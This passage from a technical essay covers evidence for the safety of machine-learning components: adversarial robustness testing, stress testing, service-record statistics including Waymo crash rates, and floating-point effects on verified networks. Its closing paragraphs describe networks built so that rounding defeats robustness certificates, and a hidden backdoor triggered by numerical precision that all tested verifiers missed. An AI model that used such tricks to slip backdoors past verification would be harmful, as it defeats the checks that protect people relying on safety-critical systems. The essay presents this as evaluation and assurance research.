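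The same thing happens in large networks. Many attacks use cross-entropy as the failure score, and its gradient shrinks towards zero as the network's probability for the correct class approaches 1. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) examined a published classifier for which the computer rounded almost every entry of the gradient to zero, so PGD was ineffective. Dividing the network's outputs by a constant made the attack far more successful without changing any of the network's decisions. Researchers call this problem gradient masking. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports it in ordinary classifiers trained on voting data.

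Query-only search needs only the network's outputs, not its gradients, so testers can use it when a supplier won't reveal the network's weights. Square Attack, for example, changes randomly chosen squares of the image and keeps a change if it raises the failure score. But each query yields only one new score, while one gradient calculation shows how to change every pixel.

Different attacks fail on different networks, so Croce and Hein combined four of them into AutoAttack. It consists of two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, an attack that looks for the smallest change to an image that alters the classifier's answer, and Square Attack. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. They ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, and for all but two it found lower robustness than the original paper had reported. For 13 classifiers, the difference was more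 than ten percentage points.

### A defence that passed AutoAttack

A fixed set of attacks can miss a weakness that an attack designed for a particular defence would find. A well-documented case is a defence called "ensemble everything everywhere", which makes several noisy copies of each image at different resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of the network. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, first confirmed that it did well against AutoAttack. They then adapted their attack to the defence step by step, allowing each pixel to change by up to 8/255, or eight brightness levels.

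| Attack | Correct on CIFAR-10 | Correct on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| As above, but aimed at a copy of the network that simply averages its predictions | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| As above, with gradients averaged over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| As above, with further standard improvements | 11.3% | 13.8% |

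Each figure comes from only 100 images, but the drop is far too large to be chance. The defence's rule for combining predictions had hidden the useful gradients, and its random noise had made the rest unreliable. None of the adaptations required a new technique.

In the first version of the report, from November 2024, a bug let the attack change pixels by up to ten times the permitted amount, so some of the failures the report counted were not valid. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the altered images and checking them with a separate program.

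Adapted attacks have continued to expose weak defences. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), compressing images of web-shop pages as JPEGs left a model with 40.0% accuracy against an attack that didn't account for the compression, but only 8.3% against one that did. But adapted attacks don't always succeed. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and reconstruct an image. One failed under adapted attacks, while those that produced more realistic images lost little accuracy.

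In April 2026, the best network on RobustBench, a public robustness leaderboard, classified 73.71% of CIFAR-10 images correctly when attacks could change each pixel by up to 8/255. An ordinary network classified 94.78% correctly without an attack and 0.0% with one. The second-placed network had scored 75.28% against AutoAttack, but an adapted attack reduced this to 73.10%.

Each of these scores applies to only one type and size of change. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, tested a network that got 67.8% of images right under the usual limit on each pixel. When the limit applied instead to the total change across all pixels, which let an attack concentrate on a few of them, the network got about 10% right. Rankings also depend on the size of the change. When the change was measured a third way, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved at least five places in the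 ranking as the limit varied. A curve of accuracy against the size of the change is therefore more informative than a single score.

### How to judge a search that finds nothing

If a requirement covers every allowed input, one valid failure shows that the component does not meet it. If a search finds no failures, the component may be robust, or the search may have been too weak. Goodfellow and Papernot explain in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* that testing gives a lower limit on the number of failures, whereas a safety argument needs an upper limit.

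Accuracy under attack is an upper limit on a network's true robustness, and a stronger attack can only lower that limit. A proof gives a lower limit. For one of Kaulen's networks, the verifier proved 35.5% of images robust and left 1.3% unresolved, so the true figure lies between 35.5% and 36.8%. The leader on RobustBench scores 73.71%, about twice as high, but without a proof its true figure could be anywhere up to that score.

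Testers can check how strong an attack is by running it on a network with a known failure. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) replace only the last layer of the defended network, training the new layer so that every test image has at least one nearby image that gets a different answer. Then they run the original attack on the modified network. If the attack often misses these planted examples, its failure to find examples in the real network is not reliable evidence that the network is robust.

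Zimmermann and colleagues applied this test to the published evaluations of 13 defences. An evaluation passed if its attack succeeded on at least 95% of images, and 11 failed. In one case, the attack found the planted examples for only 4% of images because a programming error changed the network's behaviour during the attack. After the researchers corrected the error and gave the attack more steps, the defence's accuracy under attack fell from 60.15% to at most 1%. The original evaluation of "ensemble everything everywhere" passed on only 60% of images, so this test would have given a warning.

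Passing this test is necessary but does not prove that an evaluation is sound. Two flawed evaluations passed, one because the planted examples were so easy to find that random guessing succeeded more than three quarters of the time. Testers should therefore also run a random search and check that the attack does much better. Increasing the number of attack steps also helps, because if the result keeps getting worse, the search has not finished.

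Apparent failures also need checking, because counting invalid ones makes a network look worse than it is. The altered image must lie within the permitted limits, and the original answer must still be correct. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, showed people images that had fooled their best network. From this small study, they estimate that about 10% of attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer fit their original label. In one example, people no longer agreed that the picture showed a horse.

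### Searching for sequences of events

A braking or collision-avoidance system acts over many seconds, so testers search over sequences of events in a simulator. Engineers call this falsification when the aim is to find any sequence that violates a requirement. An unrestricted search may return an absurd sequence, such as a sensor error of 100 metres at every moment. Adaptive stress testing looks instead for the most likely sequence that ends in failure. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem as

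$$\max_{a_0,\dots,a_t} P(s_0,a_0,\dots,s_t,a_t)\quad\text{such that}\quad s_t\in E,$$

where each $a$ is a disturbance, such as a gust or a sensor error, each $s$ is a state of the simulation, and $E$ is the set of failures, such as collisions.

A program usually learns through reinforcement learning to choose the disturbances. It loses points for every unlikely disturbance and many more if the run ends without a failure. The second penalty is smaller if the vehicles came close to each other, so the program can improve before it has caused a collision. It doesn't need access to the internal workings of the system under test.

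Suppose a collision requires sensor errors adding up to four standard deviations. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, four errors of one standard deviation each are about 400 times as likely as one error of four and three of zero. The search therefore favours small, persistent errors, which engineers might overlook if they tested only large ones.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) describes the method for systems such as aircraft collision avoidance and cars. A variant searches for failures that occur in one system but not in another, which could help engineers compare a new version with the old one. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) applies the method to software that predicts an aircraft's path.

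Until recently, researchers had tested such methods on cars mostly with simple driving software. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested them on a commercial planner for self-driving trucks. In the test scenario, a vehicle cuts in front of the truck, and the search adds errors to the vehicle's perceived position. The truck never collided in 2,000 runs with random errors. After training, adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs. A second method, which trains a generative model on the most dangerous errors found so far, caused one in 3.1% of 300 runs.

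The method that found fewer collisions may have been more useful. Adaptive stress testing tended to repeat one pattern, while this method's collisions were more varied and far more likely under the assumed error distribution. In four of its nine collisions, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the crash. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner.

### From failures found to a failure probability

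The share of failures in an adversarial search depends on how good the search is and how long it has run. This search chose errors to cause collisions, so the 94.6% is not the truck's failure probability. The 2,000 random runs had no failures, so by the zero-failure rule that probability is at most 0.15%, with 95% confidence, for this scenario and error distribution.

Importance sampling can recover a probability if the testers know how likely their method was to choose each input. They draw $n$ inputs from a distribution $q$ that favours failures. They then weight each failure by its probability under the operational profile $p$ divided by its probability under $q$, so a failure that $q$ produces too often counts for less:

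$$\Pr(\text{failure})\approx\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}_f(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

As before, $\mathbf{1}_f$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

The runway detector's approach angles are normally distributed with a mean of 3 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.5. Suppose it fails on every approach steeper than 5 degrees. Such approaches have a probability of about 3.2 in 100,000, so 1,000 random tests would probably include none. If testers centre the distribution on 5 degrees instead, about half of the tests fail. A failure just above 5 degrees gets a weight of about 0.0003, and steeper ones get less. The weighted average is about 3.2 in 100,000, with a standard error of around 7% after 1,000 tests. Random testing would need about seven million tests for the same precision.

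The estimate can also be badly wrong without warning. If the detector also fails on every approach shallower than 1 degree, the true failure probability is twice as high. But tests centred on 5 degrees will almost never include such an approach, so the estimate stays the same and looks just as precise. Importance sampling depends on how well the earlier search found the failure regions, so a method that keeps finding the same collision is a poor basis for it. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) derives error margins that hold for a limited number of weighted samples. Even with such margins, the result depends on the profile being accurate far from its centre, where data are scarcest.

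### Do tiny pixel changes matter?

Critics of adversarial testing object that carefully chosen changes to thousands of pixels hardly ever occur in service. A simple calculation supports them. Suppose a network adds up the 3,072 pixel values of a small colour image with weights of equal size, so that changing one pixel shifts the total by one unit. An attack that moves every pixel in the worst direction shifts the total by 3,072 units, while random noise of the same size mostly cancels out and typically shifts it by about 55. Real networks are more complicated, but ordinary camera noise is similarly unlikely to match the worst case. The noise that made Airbus's taxiing classifier fail on most images was worst-case noise of this kind.

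The allowed distance is also hard to justify. Goodfellow and Papernot call the usual limits "somewhat arbitrary". Researchers choose them because people agree that such small changes should not alter the answer, rather than because cameras produce such changes.

Making a network robust to these changes also tends to lower its accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust networks with ordinary ones. The 98 in the main CIFAR-10 group averaged 87.5% accuracy on unaltered images, about 7.6 percentage points less than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, and 53.4% under AutoAttack. If an ordinary network got every attacked image wrong, the average robust network would make fewer mistakes overall only if more than about 12% of all inputs were attacked.

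One argument for adversarial testing is that an attacker can choose the moment when a mistake does the most harm, so the average number of mistakes is the wrong measure. This is a good reason to test small changes across the whole image if someone could tamper with the camera's data. It is a weaker reason if the attacker puts a sticker on a No Entry sign, which changes a few pixels a lot. The results of Scionis and colleagues suggest that robustness to small changes across the whole image may offer little protection against such stickers.

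Defenders also argue that adversarial testing reveals natural weaknesses. In *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) describe software agents that, on average, navigated mazes as well as people. An adversarial search found simple mazes in which the agents never reached the goal, and random sampling almost never produced such mazes. In other tests, adversarial searches took minutes to find failures that would have taken random testing days. This is strong evidence for adversarial search, but the maze search changed the layout, not individual pixels, so it gives little reason to think that tiny pixel changes reveal the failures that matter in service.

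### Weather, blur and other plausible changes

Testers can run the same search over physical changes, such as fog, low sun, rain on the lens or motion blur, instead of pixel changes. *RobustBench* (2020) treats common image corruptions as a separate type of change. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes adaptive stress testing for ships, where the disturbances can include weather forces and sensor noise.

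Engineers can calculate limits for physical changes. Suppose a taxiing aircraft turns at up to 10 degrees per second and its camera exposes each image for a hundredth of a second. The view shifts by up to 0.1 degrees during the exposure. If the image is 1,920 pixels wide and covers 60 degrees, the blur is up to about three pixels long. A search over blur lengths from zero to three pixels covers the blur that such turns can produce, whereas a limit of 8/255 per pixel is not based on a physical calculation like this.

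These searches also involve few unknowns, such as fog density, sun height and blur length, so a query-only method can explore them thoroughly. The search should include intermediate values, because partial fog can be worse than full fog, as it was for one of Ghalan and colleagues' steering networks. Engineers can also estimate how often such conditions occur. For example, airports record visibility, so engineers can weight a failure in dense fog realistically when they estimate the failure probability. No comparable records exist for adversarial pixel patterns.

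## How much can experience in service count?

In service, a component receives inputs in the proportions in which they occur, so nobody has to estimate an operational profile or judge whether simulated fog is realistic. This makes a long service record with no reported failures persuasive. But a record takes years to build up, covers a product that may have changed in the meantime, and contains only the failures that somebody noticed.

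### What existing rules require

DO-178C lets developers claim some certification credit for "product service history". They mostly want this credit for software that already runs in another industry, or that regulators have approved only for a less critical role. They must know exactly which version ran and when, and show that it stayed stable. The conditions of use must resemble those on the new aircraft, users must have had a dependable way to report problems, and the record must be long enough to support the claim. Developers must also account for the errors that were found and the changes they made.

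Car makers can offer a similar "proven in use" argument, which ISO's *Road vehicles functional safety supporting processes* covers. A worked example from ISO (2012) defines the item the maker wants credit for, analyses what has changed, and sets target values. For ASIL D, the most demanding automotive integrity level, ISO 26262 requires 70% confidence that potentially dangerous incidents occur less than once per billion hours. Showing this takes about 1.2 billion incident-free hours, which a million cars would accumulate in three years if each ran for 400 hours a year.

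An ML component makes these conditions harder to meet. Suppose an airline uses the runway-sign detector to show signs to pilots. A new file of weights changes the detector as much as new code would, so the airline must record which file each aircraft carried. Flight hours are a poor measure of exposure, because a ten-hour flight may include only ten signs. A pilot who sees a sign that the detector missed will stop the aircraft, and may not think the miss is worth reporting. If pilots report only one miss in ten, the recorded miss rate will be a tenth of the true rate.

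### The limit for very rare failures

The zero-failure rule applies to hours in service as well as to tests. To show with 95% confidence that catastrophic failures occur at an average rate of at most one per $10^9$ hours, operators need about $3\times10^9$ hours without one. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take about a century to accumulate those hours.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that no statistical method gets around this. They found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how failures become rarer as developers remove faults, still require far too much testing. They also considered running several separately written programs side by side. This would help greatly if the programs failed independently, but engineers cannot safely assume that they do.

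Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar limit by Bayesian reasoning. Suppose that an engineer starts with no opinion, treats every failure rate as equally plausible, and then sees $t$ hours without a failure. The probability of another $s$ hours without a failure is

$$\frac{t}{t+s}.$$

After a million hours without a failure, the chance of completing another million without one is therefore only one half, and the chance of completing another billion is about one in a thousand. Higher confidence must come from something other than the service record.

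In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. US roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance. Demonstrating other safety claims would take up to hundreds of billions of miles. They concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

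Showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers takes more miles than showing that it is no worse. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's figure of 5 billion miles to show a 20% improvement. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 55 deaths and a fleet that is 20% safer would have about 44, a difference only slightly larger than chance variation. The paper criticizes RAND, Mobileye and Volvo for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. That criticism is fair when a fleet has had two or three crashes, but the inaccuracy makes little difference at 44 deaths.

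### Adding a cautious prior belief

Engineers usually have an opinion about a product before it enters service, because they have already analysed and tested it. An ordinary Bayesian calculation would require them to give a probability to every possible failure rate, which nobody can justify. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial belief, such as 80% confidence that the rate is below some value. It then uses the least favourable distribution that fits this belief. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) developed an early version for expert judgements about software, and *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) applied the approach to cars.

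Suppose the requirement is at most one fatal crash per 100 million miles, or $10^{-8}$ per mile. Before deployment, the engineers are 90% confident that the true rate is at most a tenth of that, $10^{-9}$. The least favourable distribution puts the 90% at exactly $10^{-9}$, the worst rate that the belief allows. It puts the other 10% just above $10^{-8}$, where the car violates the requirement but is still quite likely to have a clean record. After $n$ miles without a fatal crash, the engineers' confidence that the car meets the requirement is at least

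$$\frac{0.9\,e^{-10^{-9}n}}{0.9\,e^{-10^{-9}n}+0.1\,e^{-10^{-8}n}}.$$

For 100 million miles, this is $0.814/(0.814+0.037)$, or 95.7%. The zero-failure rule would require 300 million miles for 95% confidence, but that confidence level is not the probability that this car is good.

The distance needed depends heavily on the prior belief:

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most $10^{-9}$ | Clean miles for 95% confidence | Clean miles for 99% confidence |
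|---|---|---|
| 90% | 83 million | 266 million |
| 50% | 327 million | 511 million |
| 10% | 571 million | 755 million |

Engineers who start out 50% confident need more miles than under the zero-failure rule. The saving in the first row comes entirely from the prior belief, so the design, proofs and tests have to justify that 90%. At aviation's strictest level, almost all the confidence has to come from this earlier evidence. If the limit is $10^{-9}$ failures per hour and engineers are already 90% confident that the rate is no higher than $10^{-10}$, a million flight hours without a failure raise their confidence that the system meets the limit to 90.01%.

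Early versions of the method were for systems such as nuclear protection software, which must get through testing without a failure. AI systems do fail in operation, so the 2019 paper also allows for failures. Engineers then need a second belief, about the lowest possible failure rate. In the example, if that rate is $10^{-10}$, one fatal crash in the first 100 million miles lowers the guaranteed confidence from 95.7% to 19%, because a car that good would hardly ever crash and a bad car becomes the more likely explanation. If the lowest possible rate is $5\times10^{-10}$, the confidence falls only to 54%. Few engineers could justify choosing one of these rates over the other, so I would not put much weight on the exact figure after a crash.

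Both calculations also treat each mile as independent of the others. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) drops this assumption by adding a second unknown, the probability that one failure directly follows another.

### The record of driverless taxis

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has the best-documented record of any driverless fleet. It is the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas. It compares its crashes with those of all human drivers on similar streets in the same areas, giving more weight to the places where its cars drive most.

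| Outcome | Waymo vehicles in such crashes, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row corresponds to about three crashes, compared with the 58 the benchmark predicts. With so few crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be between 85% and 99%. Waymo gives no separate result for fatal crashes because it considers its mileage too small for that result to be statistically significant.

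An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) also found that Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, started with 1,692 federal crash records for 2021 to 2024. They removed duplicates, crashes off public roads and incidents that were not really crashes, then kept only those they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. This left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 81% fewer injury crashes, very close to Waymo's own figure.

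None of the 64 crashes was fatal, but this is only weak evidence that the fleet has fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. At the human rate in the study, 50 million miles would produce 1.1 fatal crashes on average, so average human drivers would have a one-in-three chance of having none over that distance. Over 271 million miles, the same rate gives about six, and a fleet would need to have at most one to be clearly better than the human average.

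The choice of comparison group makes a large difference in some cities. In San Francisco, IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was only 35% below that of human drivers, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The two figures cover different kinds of crash. IIHS also compared Waymo with human drivers across the whole urban area, including Oakland, but Waymo's cars drove mainly in the denser city, where people probably crash more often.

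Several other criticisms apply to one or both studies:

- Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. Without this correction, the reduction would still be about three quarters.
- Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes were empty, so fewer people could get hurt. This can't explain the similar reduction in airbag deployments, since the airbags work with or without passengers.
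- Both comparisons exclude motorways, and the cities have little snow. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.
- The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car can beat it and still make mistakes that a careful driver would not.

Studies with other kinds of data support the overall result. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles that found 90% fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers in the latest vehicles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types without using mileage. If a fleet's intersection crashes fall by more than its crashes overall, they make up a smaller share of the total, and the mix agrees with Waymo's crash rates on this point.

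The evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than average human drivers on these streets is therefore strong, but it is still far from what aviation requires. At an average of 20 miles per hour, 271 million miles take about 14 million hours. Even with no serious crashes, that many hours would support an upper limit of only about $2\times10^{-7}$ serious crashes per hour, which does not meet the objective for a hazardous failure, let alone the stricter one for a catastrophic failure.

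### From the fleet to one component

A crash rate measures the combined performance of the whole vehicle and its support staff. If a component fails in a share $c$ of encounters, and the other layers fail to correct a share $m$ of those failures, the system fails in a share $c \times m$. The fleet record gives only the product. One collision per million encounters with pedestrians could mean that the camera network misses one pedestrian in 10,000 and the other layers correct 99% of the misses, or that the network misses one in ten and the other layers correct 99.999%.

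The second network would be dangerous in a product with fewer layers of protection, so a good fleet record provides almost no evidence that it would be safe to reuse elsewhere. Waymo's layers include people, since a car can ask a remote agent for help in an unusual situation.

To learn about the component itself, engineers have to log its errors before another layer corrects them. If a laser scanner detects 10,000 pedestrians and the camera network finds 9,990 of them, the network's estimated miss rate is one in a thousand, but this estimate leaves out every pedestrian that both missed. If heavy rain affects both sensors, the network's true miss rate is higher than the estimate. Later images can also reveal earlier misses, as when the component detects a sign only at close range, but they don't reveal signs that it never detects.

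### How much history a new version inherits

On a strict view, retraining resets a service record to zero, just as it resets a count of tests. Robotaxi companies change their software too often to build up a long record under this rule. Waymo's published rates combine all its releases, which it defends as common practice in road safety research and necessary for statistical power. This is reasonable for measuring the fleet's effect on public safety but not for approving the newest release, because a much worse release can barely change the combined rate. Suppose a release has driven 5 million of the 271 million miles and has injury crashes at twice the usual rate. It adds three or four extra crashes to about 180, which raises the combined rate from 0.67 to 0.68 per million miles. Waymo evaluates each candidate release separately before deployment rather than relying on the combined record.

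Engineers can count part of an old version's service record towards a new version if they have good reason to think that the new one is no worse. If they are 99% confident that the old version meets a limit, and 95% confident that the new one is no worse, they can be at least 94% confident that the new one meets the limit. More miles with the old version cannot raise this minimum above 95%, so the comparison between versions soon matters more than the length of the record.

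With recorded data, that comparison takes fairly little labelling. When two versions give the same answer for an image, both are right or both are wrong, so only the images on which they differ affect the comparison. Suppose they disagree about whether a sign is present in 500 of a million recorded images. People check only those 500 and find the new version wrong in 200 and the old one wrong in 300. The new version therefore makes 100 fewer errors per million images.

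However, a system can become less safe even when its ML core makes fewer errors. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) notes that changing the ML core also changes which failures the safety subsystem has to tolerate. An old sign detector might miss many single images, which Pai's confirmation step can tolerate because it looks at 12. A new one might miss fewer images overall but miss all 12 whenever the sign is wet, so the component would fail more often.

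*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes extensions of conservative Bayesian inference that let evidence from before a change count after it. One assumes the change is an improvement, which engineers would have to justify with comparisons like the one above. Another relies on prior confidence that the software contains no faults, which may suit a simple safety subsystem but hardly a perception network.

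The same paper describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which an operator deploys a few vehicles first and expands as evidence accumulates. Littlewood and Strigini's formula shows why small steps help. After a million miles without a failure, the chance of driving another million without one is 50%, but the chance for another 100,000 is 91%. Each step exposes the public to a limited risk and provides evidence for the next. A major update interrupts this process, so a company that retrains every month benefits much less than one that retrains every two years, although the slower company leaves known faults in service for longer.

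### Shadow operation, drift and near misses

Shadow operation lets a new version of a component gather experience before it controls anything. The component processes live inputs in a real vehicle, but its outputs are only logged. If 500 aircraft each made four flights a day and passed ten signs per flight, a detector in shadow operation would process 20,000 signs a day. An airport map and the aircraft's position could supply most of the correct answers for checking its outputs. Many of those encounters would involve the same signs, though, so they would provide much less evidence than 20,000 independent tests.

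Shadow operation works well for a component that only recognises things. It works less well for one that steers or brakes, because the vehicle never acts on the component's outputs. If the component were steering, a small error would shift the car and change the next image, which might lead to a larger error. In shadow operation the human driver keeps the car in its lane, so errors never build up in this way.

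Even a component with fixed weights can get worse in service, because the world around it changes. An airport may install new signs, or a camera lens may become scratched. Engineers can look for such drift by comparing recent inputs with older ones. Suppose the share of sign encounters that happen in fog at dusk rises from 0.1% to 2%. A sample of 1,000 encounters would then contain about 20 of them instead of one, which is easy to notice. Detecting a change from failures alone takes far longer. If the failure rate doubled from $2\times10^{-4}$ to $4\times10^{-4}$, the same 1,000 encounters would probably contain no failures. But a check on weather would not reveal a new style of sign, so engineers also need to watch the component's outputs, for example how often it disagrees with the map. When they find a change, the older service record no longer supports a claim about current operation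 unless they reweight it.

Near misses, such as emergency braking just before a collision, are much more common than crashes, so they give earlier warning, but they are harder to count consistently. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calculated 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles. This is not directly comparable with the human rate of about 2.1 police-reported crashes, because the incidents include near misses and software anomalies that no human driver would report, and they come from several places while the mileage covers only California. Counts also depend on reporting rules, which change. In June 2025, US regulators raised the damage threshold for reports on automated vehicles, so a drop in reports after that date would not necessarily mean fewer collisions.

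A falling number of near misses can be a bad sign. If a new version of a car's pedestrian detector fails to detect some pedestrians that the old version detected, the car will not brake hard for them, and the log will contain fewer emergency stops even though a collision has become more likely. Near misses are therefore most useful when engineers identify them independently of the component under assessment, for example with a separate sensor that measures how close the car came to a pedestrian.

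## Does a result about the trained model hold for the deployed software?

Engineers train and analyse a network on powerful computers, using a framework such as PyTorch or TensorFlow. The aircraft runs it on different hardware and software. Engineers can rely on an earlier proof or test only if they can show that moving the network to the aircraft did not change the outputs that matter.

### From the training framework to the aircraft

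Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint report by EASA and the avionics company Daedalean, follow a network through this process:

| Step | What happens | What can change the output |
|---|---|---|
| Export | The framework writes the network to a neutral file format such as ONNX and leaves out the parts that only training needs | Some layers work differently in training and in use, and two programs may treat image edges or default settings differently |
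| Optimisation | Software merges operations and picks the fastest version of each, and engineers may prune (remove) weights | A new order of additions changes the rounding, and pruning changes the function itself |
| Quantisation | Engineers replace 32-bit floating-point numbers with, for example, 8-bit integers | Weights and intermediate values move to the nearest permitted value |
| Compilation | A model compiler turns the network into instructions for the target processor | The compiler may contain bugs or implement an operation differently |
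| Execution | The processor runs the instructions on live images | Parallel units may add numbers in a varying order, and the images may arrive in a different encoding |

Quantisation usually changes the numbers far more than ordinary rounding does. In the simplest scheme, a value $x$ becomes the whole number nearest to $x/s$, where $s$ is the step size. For weights between −1 and 1 and 8 bits, $s$ is 2/255, so rounding changes each weight by up to 0.0039. A neuron with 100 inputs between 0 and 1 can then be off by up to 0.39, but the errors mostly cancel and typically add up to about 0.013. Developers can simulate this rounding during training so that the network adapts to it.

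Pruning a network may alter many of its answers even if its accuracy stays the same. Cima and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing about 30% of a network's operations changed its error rate on CIFAR-10 from 6.75% to 6.60%. Those two error rates would be possible even if the original and pruned networks misclassified entirely different images.

Engineers cannot always inspect the later steps. The CoDANN II project, which ended in 2021, found that processors with certification evidence were too slow for camera-based networks. Graphics processors were fast enough, but their makers kept much of the hardware and driver software secret. Engineers can see more of how a custom chip works, but somebody has to design and verify it.

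### Rounding near a decision boundary

Most verifiers treat a network as a function computed with exact real numbers. But the deployed software usually uses 32-bit floating-point numbers, which have about seven significant decimal digits, and rounds after every operation.

Suppose that for some image, exact arithmetic gives "sign" a score of 5.0000001 and "no sign" a score of 5. Near 5, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.0000005 apart, so the software rounds both scores to 5. It then has to break the tie and may report "no sign". A proof that "sign" always scores higher is correct for the real-valued network but not for the software.

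The order of operations can also change the result. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give the example of $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$. Working from left to right, a program using 32-bit floating-point numbers gets 0, because it cannot store $2^{24}+1$ and rounds it back to $2^{24}$. If it subtracts first, it gets 1. Parallel processors use an order that suits the hardware, and that order can depend on how many images they process at once.

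Rounding can break a property that designers built into a network. In exact arithmetic, SoftSign, the function $x/(|x|+1)$, never decreases as $x$ rises, so designers might choose it for a monotonic network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that in 32-bit arithmetic SoftSign returns 0.9375 for an input of 15 but about 0.93749994 for an input of 15.00000286. For the larger input, the program rounds the denominator up from 16.00000286 to 16.00000381, which is enough to make the result fall. ReLU avoids this problem because it involves no rounding.

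### Proofs that failed in the real software

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on MILP, was unsound because of floating-point error. They dimmed images that it had proved robust until the proof only just succeeded. They then took the permitted image that MIPVerify identified as closest to changing the answer and added random changes of up to 0.0000002 per pixel, staying within the permitted limits, until the real software gave a wrong answer.

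They tried this on 64 images with five of PyTorch's methods for computing convolutions, the main operation in image networks. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an image that MIPVerify had ruled out. A fast method that rounds more heavily accounted for 32 of the 82.

The dimmed images were chosen to lie at the limit of what MIPVerify could prove robust. CROWN's bounds are looser and leave some margin. It proved 29 of the 32 original images of handwritten digits robust but none of the dimmed versions, so it produced no false proofs for the dimmed images.

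This kind of slack does not always protect against rounding. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, studied a formally verified certifier that uses Lipschitz bounds and exact arithmetic. On three ordinary networks, his search found false certificates only when the permitted change to the whole image was about 0.000002 or less. It found none among the test images at the usual limits.

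Murray then added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and cancelled the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but in 32-bit arithmetic, rounding such large numbers loses the small digits that carry the signal. The altered network still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly. The certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 images, and he found a counterexample for 24 of them. For a CIFAR-10 network altered in the same way, he refuted 7.9% of the certificates.

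Szász and colleagues hid a neuron that computes a sum like the one above and uses the result to switch on bad behaviour. One of their networks classified 98.11% of digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. All ten verifier configurations they tested missed a backdoor triggered by a precision different from the one the verifier used. Another network scored 98.11% when a graphics processor handled ten images at a time and 0.11% when it handled one at a time.

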